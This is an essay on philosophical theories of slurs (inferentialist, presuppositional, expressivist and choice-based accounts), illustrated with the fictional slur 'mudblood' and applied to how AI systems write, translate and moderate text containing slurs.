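# Which Theory of Slurs Should Guide AI Systems?

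## What is a slur, and what must an AI system decide about one?

A slur is a word that by convention disparages people for belonging to an ethnic, religious, sexual or other group. Philosophers wrote little about slurs before this century. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) attributes this to a nearly universal assumption that slurs offend because of what they mean. Serious critics, including Stojnić and Lepore, now dispute that assumption. The dispute has also come to matter in practice, because AI systems write, translate and screen enormous quantities of text, and slurs come up in all three tasks.

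"Mudblood" is an invented slur from the Harry Potter novels, a deeply offensive word for a witch or wizard born to non-magical parents. "Muggle-born" refers to the same people without the insult, and philosophers call such a word the slur's neutral counterpart. Stojnić and Lepore use "mudblood" in their examples because even a quoted slur can hurt people, though they reject any blanket ban on quoting real ones.

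The words we call slurs are older than the category. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, searched a large corpus of newspapers and magazines for the phrase "racial slur" and found it 17 times before 1960, mostly referring to slighting remarks and not to particular words. He found it 2,015 times in the 1980s, almost always referring to a word or expression. On his account, people who call a word a slur mean that it insults a group defined by something like race, religion or sexual orientation, that the contempt is undeserved, and that the word is a public concern and not just bad manners. Sailing enthusiasts who call motorboat owners "stinkpotters" disparage a group, but hardly anyone would call that word a slur.

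Diaz Legaspe (2019), in *What is a slur?*, observes that even scholars who seem to agree on a definition of slurs classify particular words differently. Mühlebach (2023), in *A non-ideal approach to slurs*, reserves the term for words that openly reinforce an existing structure of oppression, which excludes insulting words for white people. She accepts that this departs from ordinary usage, which the wider definition given above follows more closely. A developer who writes "no slurs" into a policy still has to decide which words the policy covers.

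### Swear words, insults and neutral counterparts

Draco, a schoolmate who despises Hermione, might say "damn", call her a know-it-all, or call her a mudblood. The swear word breaks a rule of polite speech and needs no target. The insult is about Hermione and her conduct. The slur targets every muggle-born witch and wizard, including those Draco has never met. Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *Slurring Words*, make the same distinction between insults and slurs: a person can call someone a moron without disparaging every mentally disabled person, whereas a racial slur aimed at one person seems to disparage the whole group.

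Words like "thief" also condemn, and people apply them to groups as well as individuals. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (Gray, 2024) distinguishes them from slurs on the grounds that a person can deserve reproach for stealing, but not for having non-magical parents, as the fictional slur "Mudblood" implies. A profanity filter therefore checks for something different from a slur filter, and a thoroughly bigoted paragraph can pass it.

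Neutral counterparts are not always as clear as "muggle-born" is for "mudblood". Mühlebach discusses the philosopher Lauren Ashwell's objection that "a woman who has sex with many partners" still carries the insult of the common slur it paraphrases, because "many" here means more than people think a woman should have. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, goes further and argues that even a standard slur and its supposed counterpart only overlap, both in the people they are presumed to cover and in the stereotypes attached to them. An AI system told to "replace the slur with the neutral term" can easily do so for "mudblood", but there may be no neutral term for some gendered slurs.

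### Use and mention

Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means talking about the word or reporting someone's use of it. Draco uses "mudblood" when he says that Hermione is one. A teacher mentions the word when she says that "mudblood" has eight letters or that it is a slur.

The distinction is clear in examples like these but hard to state in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) reviews several attempts and finds none that every theorist of quotation could accept. Quotation marks don't settle the matter either, because speech has no obvious equivalent and writers often use italics or indentation instead. Some sentences also use and mention the same words at once. If a newspaper reports that Draco wants the school "rid of mudbloods", the quoted words complete the reporter's own sentence and also record Draco's choice of language.

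Gray collects cases in which the public confuses mentioning a slur with using it. Many headlines report that someone "used" a slur when the person had mentioned it. In one case, a Wisconsin school district with a zero-tolerance policy fired a Black security guard for saying the n-word while telling a student not to call him that. The district rehired him after a petition. Its rule depended only on whether he had said the word, which is the easiest thing to check and is also what a keyword filter checks.

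### Derogation and offence

Derogation is something a speaker does to a target, while offence is a reaction in hearers, and either can occur without the other. *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs* (Liu, 2021) gives an example of hidden derogation, in which a police officer lost his job for calling the Boston Red Sox player Carl Crawford "Monday", which was a covert slur for Black people in local slang. Speakers choose such codes so that outsiders will not take offence. A list of banned words could catch this slur only by also flagging ordinary references to the day of the week.

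Liu's example of offence without derogation comes from a university class on a documentary about James Baldwin. The professor, Laurie Sheck, asked why the film's title had softened the n-word in Baldwin's original remark, and said the word as she asked. A student took offence and protested. Liu holds that a quotation like hers derogates nobody, however much it upsets people. Gray leaves open whether a mentioned slur can derogate.

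Other writers similarly separate derogation from offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out that a racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none are there to hear it, and Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, treats derogation as independent of anyone's taking offence. An open textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Language, Power, and Privilege*, defines derogation by the speaker's attitude. That definition already leans towards one of the rival theories, which a definition based on what the speaker does would avoid. Liu complains that almost every theory of slurs conflates derogation and offence. If he is right, it is useful to ask which of the two a theory explains.

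How a slur comes across also depends on who is speaking. A muggle-born wizard who greets a muggle-born friend as "mudblood" is an in-group speaker, meaning a member of the group the slur targets, while Draco is an out-group speaker. Kind feelings do not seem to be enough to make a slur acceptable from an out-group speaker, since "I love mudbloods, they are my favourite wizards" still grates. In-group speakers have more freedom to use the word, and reclamation, the practice by which members of a targeted group turn a slur to their own purposes, depends on that freedom. Text often gives no sign of which group its author belongs to.

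### Speaker, carrier and judge

An AI system can relate to a slur in three ways. It is a speaker when it writes the word in its own text. It is a carrier when it translates, transcribes or quotes someone else's words. It is a judge when it classifies someone else's text, which it can usually do without producing the word.

The carrier's role is the awkward one because conveying a slur faithfully means writing it. A translator who turns Draco's "mudblood" into the local equivalent of "muggle-born" makes him sound more polite than he was. The roles also mix when an AI edits a user's story, since it carries the user's words and adds some of its own.

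Developers steer these decisions with different tools. One is a model specification, a document in which a developer states how its AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's own a "formal framework for model behavior". A specification applies most directly to the speaker and the carrier, although a general-purpose model can also act as a judge when a user asks it to.

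A classifier with a threshold gives each text a score, and the site that runs it hides texts that score above a chosen cut-off or sends them to a moderator. For example, Google's Perspective API scores online comments for "toxicity", though its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. According to an explanation quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. One reply in the same discussion suggests starting at 0.7 for a similar tool and adjusting the threshold according to whether false alarms or missed cases do more damage. The result also depends on the model. In an example from the forum-software company Discourse, a man tells a friend that he loves him, with a swear word for emphasis. Perspective's standard model flags the sentence at its default threshold, but the severe-toxicity model does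 not. Because these scores predict how readers will react, they estimate offence, and they reflect derogation only so far as readers notice it.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a content policy. People write these policies in ordinary sentences, so a policy can include an exception for quotation or in-group speech, though the model may not apply the exception correctly.

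### Six test cases

The following requests recur in later sections under their letters. "Mudblood" can stand in for the real word in the first five.

- (A) A user wants a taunt to aim at a classmate. The AI would be the speaker, and a real person would be on the receiving end. The taunt might contain a slur, but it could be just as cruel without one.
- (B) A historian asks what a slur in an old letter meant. The AI has to explain the word, which means mentioning it or finding some way around it. The historian has no quarrel with the group, and the letter-writer is probably long dead.
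- (C) A user pastes in an abusive message and wants a complaint that quotes it. Here the AI is a carrier. The user may well be the person the message was meant to hurt, and the exact wording is the evidence.
- (D) A novelist wants dialogue for a bigot. The AI composes the line, so it is a speaker in one sense, but the line belongs to a character. Within the story the character uses the slur and means it.
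- (E) A gay user writes fondly of his friends with a reclaimed word, the f-word say, and wants an edit in the same voice. The AI carries his word where he wrote it and speaks where it adds a sentence. It has only his own account of who he is.
- (F) A transcript contains a Mandarin filler word that sounds like an English slur. An AI might meet the word as a carrier, while producing the transcript, or as a judge, while screening it.

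Case F is based on a real incident. In 2020 a communications professor at the University of Southern California was lecturing on the sounds people make while they think, such as "um" in English. His Mandarin example was 那个, which literally means "that" and sounds like the n-word. Some of his students said that hearing it had hurt them. Jeshion, who teaches at the same university, describes him as apparently oblivious to the effect it might have. Stojnić and Lepore add that he had announced the word and its language beforehand, so nobody needed to be confused about it. They also note that the written characters have no offensive effect at all. How an AI system should treat the word may therefore depend a good deal on whether the transcript uses Chinese characters or an English spelling of the sound.

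The theories of slurs matter to these cases because each makes a different feature decisive. *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (Popa-Wyatt 2020) divides them into theories that trace the offence to derogatory content and theories that trace it to social or psychological facts. A finer division is more useful here. On a semantic account, the decisive feature is what the sentence states, implies or presupposes about the group. On an expressivist account, it is the attitude shown, typically contempt, so it matters whose attitude it is. On a prohibitionist account, it is whether the forbidden word appears. Stojnić and Lepore's articulation account attributes the offence to the word's sound or spelling rather than to the word itself, which is why the Mandarin filler is relevant.

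Those features do not always occur together. The complaint in case C contains the slur in full, but the user says nothing against the group and reports the sender's contempt only to object to it. In case E the word is used with affection, and case F contains the sound of a slur but no actual slur.

A developer doesn't have to pick a single feature and apply it everywhere. Jeshion argues that Stojnić and Lepore wrongly assume that one mechanism must explain every way a slur can hurt. She uses contempt to explain derogation, and adds stereotypes, the history of oppression and broken taboos to explain why people take offence.

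## Do slurs insult through what they mean?

The obvious explanation of why "mudblood" insults people is that it means something insulting. Semantic accounts share this explanation but differ on what that meaning is, and on whether a speaker who uses the word states the insulting part, takes it for granted, or only gives others reason to infer it.

### A licence to infer

The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed an old slur for Germans. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a person qualifies for the word by being German, and that the consequence of applying it is that he is barbarous and crueller than other Europeans. Dummett was an inferentialist: he held that knowing what a statement means is knowing when one may make it and what follows from accepting it. For "mudblood" the two rules would be something like this:

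- Introduction: Hermione is muggle-born, so she is a mudblood.
- Elimination: Hermione is a mudblood, so she is inferior.

Together, the rules let Draco infer from Hermione's parentage that she is inferior, without having to state, let alone defend, the general claim that muggle-borns are inferior. Robert Brandom, another inferentialist, concluded that people who reject the inference must refuse to use the word at all. Saying that Hermione isn't a mudblood wouldn't help them, because by the introduction rule that implies she isn't muggle-born, which is false.

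Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, objected that inferentialism makes implausible claims about what it takes to understand a slur. Hermione knows what "mudblood" means, yet she would never infer from her parentage that she is inferior. *Conservatives and racists* (2008) points out that a weaker requirement, that she accept the inference as correct, fails for the same reason. Williamson also imagined someone who grows up hearing only the slur and never learns the neutral word. That person could know that the word is a slur without knowing the introduction rule.

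François Recanati answers that someone can understand a word without having the concept it expresses, so Hermione can understand "mudblood" without sharing Draco's concept. Mühlebach, who defends inferentialism, argues that a linguistic community's norms determine what a sentence commits its speaker to, whatever the speaker is inclined to infer. On this view, Hermione has to know which inference the word licenses to understand it, but she doesn't have to make that inference. This looks like a good enough answer to Williamson's first case, though it changes inferentialism from a theory about how speakers reason into one about what other people may hold them to.

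### Saying that someone deserves bad treatment

On the theory that Christopher Hom published in 2008, calling Hermione a mudblood makes a claim about how people should treat her. The meaning of a slur follows a schema:

x ought to suffer p₁ … pₙ, for being d₁ … dₙ, all because x is G.

G is the group, the d's are bad qualities that a prejudiced ideology ascribes to it, and the p's are the ill-treatment that people who hold the ideology think it deserves. For "mudblood" the filled-in version might be "ought to suffer exclusion from wizarding schools, for being dirty and untrustworthy, all because she is muggle-born". In Hom's own example, a slur for Chinese people, the p's include higher college admissions standards and exclusion from managerial jobs.

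Speakers needn't have any such list in mind, just as people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. Hom is an externalist about meaning, so he thinks institutions outside the speaker's head help determine what a word means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jeshion's objection that this gets the order backwards, because slurs often help create the prejudiced institutions from which they supposedly get their meaning.

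Hom and Robert May (2013) use a shorter formula, on which a slur says that someone deserves negative moral evaluation for belonging to the group. Their most surprising result follows quickly:

1. Hermione is a mudblood if and only if she deserves negative moral evaluation for being muggle-born.
2. Nobody deserves negative moral evaluation for being muggle-born.
3. So Hermione is not a mudblood, and neither is anyone else.

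Slurs have what is called a null extension, which means that they apply to nothing, like "unicorn". The second line is a moral premise that linguistics cannot establish. "Deserves" also has to mean "actually deserves". If it meant "deserves according to the ideology", every muggle-born would be a mudblood after all.

Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, supports the result with James Baldwin's remark in a 1963 interview that he was not the n-word, he was a man. Hom takes it as beyond dispute that the remark was true, and it would have been false if the n-word simply applied to all Black people. A critic might say that Baldwin was only rejecting a label, as someone who says "I'm not cold, I'm freezing" rejects "cold" as too weak. But Baldwin went on to say that if white people think he is one, it means they need him. Hom replies that the critic's reading doesn't fit this well, because Baldwin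 wasn't saying that white people need a label to be appropriate.

On the rival view, a slur and its neutral counterpart apply to the same people, so "there are mudbloods" is true because there are muggle-borns. Jeshion (2024), in *The Truth about Slurs*, admits that this sounds bigoted but defends the view. She argues that null-extension theories cannot meet a condition on compositionality, which is how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence.

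Null extension also has odd consequences. Standard logic counts "all Fs are Gs" as true when there are no Fs, so "all mudbloods are thieves" comes out true. Soutif and Pontes quote a version of this objection in which both terms are slurs. Hom and May could reply that "all unicorns are thieves" is also vacuously true. That's right as a point of logic, but nobody says the unicorn sentence to hurt anyone, and defenders of a theory of slurs that counts the mudblood sentence as true still need to justify that result.

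### Taking contempt for granted

To presuppose something is to take it for granted instead of asserting it. "John stopped smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke. So do "John has not stopped smoking" and "Has John stopped smoking?" On a widely accepted theory, what a sentence presupposes must be part of the common ground, the assumptions that people in a conversation mutually accept. A new assumption usually becomes part of the common ground if nobody objects.

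Schlenker (2007), in *Expressive presuppositions*, applied this idea to slurs. On his account, "Hermione is a mudblood" asserts only that she is muggle-born but presupposes that the speaker believes muggle-borns are despicable. Schlenker calls these presuppositions self-fulfilling because using the word is enough to satisfy them. He thinks this is why they don't look like ordinary presuppositions.

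A hearer could accept all of that as a fact about Draco and feel no pressure to agree with him. Cepollaro (2015), in *In defence of a presuppositional account of slurs*, argues instead that once someone utters a slur, everyone present counts as sharing the attitude unless they speak up. This may help explain why people who overhear slurs often feel complicit, but the account also makes slurring sound oddly cooperative. Mark Richard objects that a driver who yells an insult at someone who cuts him off isn't proposing an assumption to his passenger and has no right to treat the passenger's silence as agreement.

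### Four sentences

The accounts give different results when the slur is used outside a plain assertion. The table shows what each one implies about the speaker's commitments.

| Sentence | Inferentialism | Hom and May | Presuppositional accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione is a mudblood. | She is inferior, because muggle-borns are. | She deserves contempt for being muggle-born. | She is muggle-born; contempt for muggle-borns is in the background. |
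| Hermione is not a mudblood. | She is not muggle-born; muggle-borns are inferior. | She does not deserve contempt for being muggle-born. | She is not muggle-born; same background. |
| If Hermione is a mudblood, Draco will leave. | Muggle-borns are inferior. | Nothing against anyone. | Same background. |
| Is Hermione a mudblood? | Muggle-borns are inferior. | Nothing against anyone. | Same background. |

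A muggle-born who overheard the second sentence probably wouldn't feel defended. The speaker seems to think that there are mudbloods and that Hermione is lucky not to be one. On Hom and May's theory, the sentence is true and even a rather decent thing to say. "Mary is not Italian" doesn't describe anyone as Italian, so "Hermione is not a mudblood" shouldn't describe anyone as deserving contempt. In *Inflammatory Language*, Lepore (2024) concludes from such pairs that the offensive element can't be something the sentence predicates of Hermione, because it remains when the speaker denies the predicate.

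Presuppositional accounts can explain this, because presuppositions normally survive negation. They also survive in questions and most conditionals, which fits the last two rows. But Lepore finds constructions that block an ordinary presupposition and leave the slur as offensive as before. "If John used to smoke, then he quit" doesn't presuppose that John smoked, because the first half supplies the assumption that the second half needs. By the same reasoning, "If muggle-borns are inferior, then Hermione is a mudblood" should be harmless, but it is still offensive. Reports behave similarly. "Mary said that John quit smoking, but he never smoked" is acceptable and presupposes nothing about John's past. But if someone reports that Draco called Hermione a mudblood and adds that muggle-borns are not despicable, the report still sounds offensive.

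The conditional is a weaker objection to Schlenker's version than to one on which the slur simply presupposes that muggle-borns are despicable. Schlenker's presupposition is about what the speaker believes, and the words "if muggle-borns are inferior" don't supply that. A fair test would be "If I believe muggle-borns are despicable, then Hermione is a mudblood", but that sentence is so strange that it's hard to know what to conclude from it. Schlenker also allows the attitude to belong, in some contexts, to someone other than the actual speaker. He could therefore say that a report sometimes conveys only Draco's contempt, but he would then have to explain why hearers so often blame the reporter too.

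### Offence without derogation

Hom and May reply that critics exaggerate how often the insult survives. "There are no mudbloods, only muggle-borns" and "Schools that treat muggle-borns as mudbloods are unjust" both contain the slur but reject the bigotry behind it. An opponent of prejudice might well want to say either sentence, yet presuppositional accounts seem to count both as contemptuous.

To explain the sentences that do disturb people, Hom and May distinguish offence from derogation. On their view, a speaker derogates someone by applying the slur's content to that person, so a speaker who says that Hermione is not a mudblood derogates no one. People may still take offence, and Hom gives two reasons why. To understand the sentence, a hearer has to sort people by the bigot's concept, just as understanding "the door isn't green" involves sorting things into green and not green. The speaker's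 choice of concept also suggests that he finds this way of sorting people appropriate.

Some speakers exploit the effect by picking a technically defensible sentence to trigger the offensive content while keeping some deniability. Hom calls this linguistic ventriloquism. For example, Draco might look straight at Hermione and say that of course nobody here is a mudblood.

Hom's appeal to the speaker's approval faces a difficulty. If that approval is only a conversational suggestion, the speaker should be able to cancel it by adding that he means nothing derogatory, but Jeshion has pointed out that adding this doesn't excuse him. Hom's other reason avoids the difficulty, because a speaker can't cancel a thought that he has already made someone have.

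*What's wrong with the truth-conditional account of slurs* (Cepollaro and Thommen 2019) rejects the reply on linguistic grounds. A thought experiment by Jeshion also suggests a way to test it. Two homophobic friends are alone with a man who barely understands English, and one of them calls him the f-word. The man has no associations with the word and never will, and the friend is not offended. Jeshion thinks it obvious that the speaker has derogated the man, even though no one there could be offended.

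Suppose that Draco, alone with a friend who shares his views, says approvingly of a classmate that at least he's not a mudblood. Nobody is offended, yet Draco seems to have disparaged muggle-borns and not just revealed that he dislikes them. If that's right, derogation itself survives negation, and Hom and May can't defend their view by distinguishing derogation from offense. But the intuition is less firm than in Jeshion's original case, and Hom could reasonably reject it.

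### Denying the content

Stojnić and Lepore object to every account in this family on the grounds that a speaker can deny what a slur supposedly means without contradiction. By comparison, it is contradictory to say "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke", or that a period lasted two weeks but not a fortnight. If "Hermione is a mudblood" meant that she deserves contempt, then "Hermione is a mudblood, but she doesn't deserve contempt for it" would also be a contradiction, but it is unpleasant rather than contradictory. "Hermione is a mudblood, but I don't believe muggle-borns are despicable" raises the same problem for Schlenker's account.

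They claim that a speaker can deny any description, attitude or feeling a theorist might propose as the slur's content, and the slur will still insult. Lepore gives the example of a recovering bigot who announces, "Our entire way of thinking about mudbloods is wrong!" They conclude that if the insult remains after the speaker denies every candidate content, it isn't a matter of content. It can't be a conversational suggestion either, because those go away when the speaker cancels them.

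Hom has two answers. One is that a speaker who calls people mudbloods while professing nothing but respect for them doesn't fully understand the word. The other relies on externalism. People used "water" competently before anyone knew its chemistry, and they could have denied that water contains hydrogen and sounded coherent, even though the denial could not have been true. The denials in Stojnić and Lepore's examples might be mistakes of this kind. This reply shows that sounding coherent doesn't prove much by itself. But Hom concedes that extending externalism from natural substances to slurs takes a substantial argument, and it is less clear what kind of inquiry would do for slurs what chemistry did for water.

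An inferentialist can say, more simply, that a speaker who denies a commitment she has taken on is still bound by it. Mühlebach holds that someone who asserts a sentence containing a slur and then rejects the claim of inferiority can be charged with conceptual confusion.

On the presuppositional side, Cepollaro argues that most accounts on which a slur implies or presupposes the insult seem to fail because they assume a rigid divide between presuppositions and conventional implicatures. Conventional implicatures are suggestions that a word carries by convention, like the contrast in "but". In *Really Expressive Presuppositions and How to Block Them*, Marques and García-Carpintero keep the presupposition but treat it as expressive, which brings them close to the theories of contempt in the next section.

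Jeshion disputes some of the examples. She agrees that a bigot can sincerely deny believing that a group is despicable, since people can look down on others without holding that belief, and she counts this against Schlenker. But she finds it linguistically odd to call someone a slur and then profess love for the group. The claim of love sounds to her like a figleaf, Jennifer Saul's term for a remark that gives cover to a bigoted one. Stojnić and Lepore find nothing linguistically wrong with saying both.

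Both sides are reporting how sentences sound to them. Stojnić and Lepore invite readers to repeat the test with real slurs. Jeshion did so because she thinks invented slurs make mistakes more likely, and she reached the opposite verdict. A sentence can sound wrong because it contradicts itself or because it's hard to imagine why anyone would say it, and listeners can't reliably tell which. The argument therefore looks strong against theories that assign slurs a definite belief, such as Schlenker's, but much weaker against theories on which using the word creates a commitment that the speaker can't disown.

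### What the author is committed to

On all these accounts, a reader should judge a sentence by what it commits its author to. By that test, the user in case C and the speaker in case F have said nothing against anybody, and in case D only the character has. The taunt in case A says something against its target even if it avoids the slur. "People with parents like yours don't belong at this school" means much the same as Hom's schema, so it is objectionable on a semantic account, although a list of banned words would miss it.

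A disclaimer attached to a slur should count for little. Defenders of these accounts can say that "no disrespect to mudbloods" doesn't withdraw the commitment. Stojnić and Lepore don't believe there is such a commitment, but they agree that the slur still offends.

Negation is harder to handle. Hom and May's theory is more plausible for "There are no mudbloods, only muggle-borns", while the presuppositional accounts are more plausible for "Hermione is not a mudblood". A moderator, human or AI, therefore has to work out whether the author is rejecting the category or using it to sort people, because a rule about the word "not" can't settle such cases.

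## Do slurs express contempt instead of describing people?

When a man complains that "that damn dog barked all night", "damn" expresses his annoyance and doesn't describe the dog. Expressivists think slurs work in much the same way. On their view, Draco's "mudblood" expresses contempt for muggle-borns by convention, and does not describe them as contemptible. That would explain why "Hermione is not a mudblood" still insults people, since "not" can reverse a claim but not an expression of contempt.

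### What "damn" adds to a sentence

The linguist Christopher Potts worked out an influential theory of words like "damn". Potts (2013) compares "The grumpy dog barked" with "The damn dog barked". "Grumpy" modifies "dog", and the rest of the sentence is then about a grumpy dog. "Damn" also attaches to "dog", but the rest of the sentence comes out as if the word were absent. The hearer gets two separate pieces of information:

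- What is said: the dog barked.
- What is expressed: the speaker is worked up about the dog.

Potts classes the expressed part as a conventional implicature. The philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the term, spent a single paragraph on it. From that paragraph Potts, in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, extracts a four-part definition:

1. A conventional implicature is part of the conventional meaning of a word.
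2. It is a real commitment, which nobody can cancel by adding a denial.
3. The person committed is the speaker of the utterance.
4. It is independent of what is said.

"Damn" meets all four conditions. The annoyance comes from that one word, and it would be odd to add "but I'm perfectly happy with the dog". In one of Potts's examples, a customer complains that the instructions for a clothes dryer never said that "the damn thing" came without a plug. The annoyance is the customer's, even though the word is in a report of what the instructions said. Someone who answers "That's false" to the sentence about the dog denies only that it barked.

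This also separates "damn" from the presuppositions discussed in the last section. A presupposition can naturally repeat what everyone already knows, but Potts (2006) points out in *Into the conventional-implicature dimension* that a conventional implicature usually sounds redundant when it does so.

Potts proposed that no word contributes both to what is said and to a conventional implicature. "Mudblood" seems to do both, since it classifies Hermione as muggle-born and also insults her. McCready extended Potts's system to allow words that do both in *Varieties of conventional implicature* (2010). Hedger argues instead, in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, that slurs express contempt and have no descriptive content.

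Hedger's position is hard to maintain. If Draco calls Ron a mudblood, he is factually wrong as well as rude, because Ron comes from an old wizarding family. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises such misclassification as a problem for pure expressivism. Another problem is that slurs can be used in valid arguments. "If Hermione is a mudblood, Draco will leave" and "Hermione is a mudblood" together entail that Draco will leave, which requires the word to contribute some shared content to both sentences. On a mixed account, that content is "muggle-born".

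Potts's later paper, *The expressive dimension*, tries to measure what expressive words express. It treats these words as actions that change the "expressive setting" of a conversation. According to the encyclopedia, the setting records one person's feelings about another as an interval between −1 and 1. If Draco starts out indifferent to Hermione, the record is ⟨Draco [−1, 1] Hermione⟩. A slur might change it to ⟨Draco [−0.5, 0] Hermione⟩, and a narrower interval means a more intense feeling. But Draco could produce the same change by remarking that Hermione is late again, or by saying her name with a sneer, so the interval doesn't show that a slur insults her as a muggle-born.

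### Contempt for what someone is

Jeshion's theory, Identity Expressivism, is designed to supply what the numbers leave out. Jeshion (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a short statement of it, with three components:

- Group-designating: "mudblood" picks out the same people as "muggle-born", so "Hermione is a mudblood" is true exactly when she is muggle-born.
- Expressive: the speaker expresses contempt for muggle-borns for being muggle-born, and so presents them as morally lesser.
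- Identifying: the speaker presents being muggle-born as what Hermione fundamentally is, the fact that defines her character.

Only the group-designating component affects whether the sentence is true. Jeshion treats the whole sentence as equivalent to "Hermione is a goddamn muggle-born", or to "Hermione is a muggle-born" said in a contemptuous tone. The identifying component is the main difference from the dog example. The dog's owner is annoyed about the barking and may soon be fond of the dog again, whereas Draco's contempt is for something Hermione can't stop being.

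The theory covers what Jeshion calls weapon uses, in which a speaker aims a slur at its usual target group to derogate them. She insists that the speaker does the derogating, rather than the word. A speaker who sincerely uses a slur with full understanding expresses contempt and thereby treats the target as a lesser person. She handles gendered slurs separately, along with slurs that have a built-in stereotype.

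### Is it true that Hermione is a mudblood?

Jeshion's answer is yes, however unpleasant the sentence. Hom and May's is no, because on their theory nobody is a mudblood. Mark Richard holds that the sentence is neither true nor false. Croom (2010), in *Slurs*, quotes the passage in which Richard imagines standing next to a racist who mutters that a building is full of people he calls by a slur. Applied to Draco, the argument runs as follows:

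1. If I admit that what Draco said is true, I must believe that Hermione is a mudblood.
2. If I believe that, I think what Draco thinks, and in the way he thinks it.
3. I don't think of her in that way, so I can't admit that what he said is true.

Richard doesn't call "Hermione is a mudblood" false either. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks a false statement contains an error that adding "not" in the right place could correct, but "Hermione is not a mudblood" corrects nothing. Draco puts her in the right group but misrepresents that group as despicable.

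The argument's first step looks weak. A listener can accept Draco's information in other words ("Yes, she's muggle-born"), and may be reluctant to say "that's true" only because they don't want to sound like Draco. The encyclopedia also cites "fascist", which it counts as a slur. Calling Mussolini a fascist represents him as contemptible for his politics, which does not seem to misrepresent him. An AI system asked to fact-check Draco could avoid the dispute by replying that Hermione is muggle-born and that "mudblood" is a slur.

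### A perspective instead of a feeling

Camp (2013), in *Slurring Perspectives*, replaces contempt with something broader, a perspective. According to the encyclopedia, she means an integrated, intuitive way of thinking about a group, and a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to that perspective. Two people could share a perspective on muggle-borns even if one fears them and the other finds them funny.

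Camp uses this to explain why decent people feel implicated when they overhear a slur. Understanding the word brings the perspective to mind, so for a moment the hearer thinks of muggle-borns the way Draco does, even if she doesn't want to. The word's existence also reminds her that many people in her society think like that.

The encyclopedia objects that merely signalling a perspective doesn't normally make other people complicit in it. A driver whose bumper sticker bears a libertarian's name also signals a perspective, but other drivers don't feel complicit in libertarianism. The comparison would be closer if reading the sticker made them see the world as a libertarian does, because Camp thinks slurs do roughly that to people who understand them. Whether slurs have that effect is a question for psychologists, and the answer could differ from word to word.

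### Choosing the slur when another word was available

Draco could have said "muggle-born" instead of "mudblood". Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, argues that choosing the slur over the neutral word is enough to explain the offence. She starts from ordinary rudeness. A man who calls his mother "my old lady" in polite company shows disrespect because he could easily have said "my mother", and he can't cancel the effect by saying he meant nothing by it.

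Her Contrastive Choice Account states the conditions exactly. Let φ be contempt for muggle-borns, and suppose it is common knowledge among speakers that:

- "mudblood" is a term for muggle-borns that people associate with φ, and
- "muggle-born" is a term for the same people without that association.

A speaker who knows both facts and freely chooses "mudblood" thereby signals that he endorses φ, even if he doesn't intend to and no one notices.

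A slur is a strong signal of contempt when few people use it without feeling that contempt. If 20 out of 100 wizards despise muggle-borns, a wizard picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of despising them. If 10 of those 20 say "mudblood", and so does one of the other 80, then a wizard who says the word has a 10 in 11 chance of despising muggle-borns, or about 91 per cent.

Using a slur doesn't send the signal if the speaker doesn't know the word is a slur or has no other word to use. If someone insists on hearing exactly what Draco said, the person repeating it has no alternative word. The user in case C, whose complaint has to quote the abusive message, is in much the same position. Bolinger also distinguishes warranted offence from rational offence. If a foreigner says "mudblood" without knowing it is a slur, offence is not warranted, but it is still rational for a hearer who has no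 way of knowing that the foreigner is unaware.

Nunberg also starts from the choice of word, but he thinks the speaker is taking on a group's way of talking. He thinks a slur is derogatory because bigots use it, not the other way around. One of his examples is a university dean who said that junior scholars who put teaching before research "ain't gonna get tenure". The dean borrowed the speech of people without degrees to suggest that the point was obvious to anyone. Similarly, Draco talks the way enemies of muggle-borns talk and so counts himself among them. This explains why bigots use slurs when none of their targets are around, since using the word also shows their friends whose side they are on.

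But a speaker can borrow a voice only if they normally speak in a different one. Draco's whole family says "mudblood", so at home he isn't imitating anybody, yet he still seems to be derogating muggle-borns. Bolinger's theory has less trouble with this case, because Draco's family presumably know the neutral word and prefer the slur.

Jeshion thinks the contempt comes from a convention governing the word itself, so "mudblood" and "muggle-born" differ in meaning. Nunberg thinks they mean the same and differ only in who says them. Bolinger doesn't take sides. Her account requires an association between the slur and contempt, which a convention like Jeshion's could supply. She denies that a theory of meaning must also explain the pattern of offence.

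Expressivism has an advantage where a slur has no neutral alternative, as may be true of some gendered slurs. If a language's only word for a group were contemptuous, speakers couldn't signal contempt by choosing it over a neutral word. Bolinger replies that any offence would then come from something else, such as the knowledge that the whole community despises the group. Expressivists can give a simpler explanation, that the word expresses contempt whether or not a neutral alternative exists.

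### The Specificity Problem

Stojnić and Lepore object that any attitude a theorist assigns to slurs will be too specific to cover every competent hostile use. They call this the Specificity Problem. Camp raised an earlier version against contempt, noting that some speakers feel fear or disgust instead and others sound cheerful. Her example, adapted to Hogwarts, is a speaker who is glad the school has so many mudbloods because they bring the best food. Stojnić and Lepore add bigots who use slurs in casual conversation out of habit, without feeling anything in particular.

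They also deny that slurs behave like "damn", and compare sentences such as these:

- Hermione is a goddamn muggle-born, but I have no ill feelings toward muggle-borns.
- Hermione is a mudblood, but I have no ill feelings toward mudbloods.

They find the "goddamn" sentence linguistically faulty but not the "mudblood" sentence. If they are right, expressivists are wrong to model slurs on words like "goddamn".

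Slurs for the same group can also differ greatly in how badly they hurt, yet the schema "contempt for members of G" gives them all the same content. An expressivist could assign each word a slightly different attitude, but Stojnić and Lepore find it highly dubious that such fine distinctions explain how speakers hear the words.

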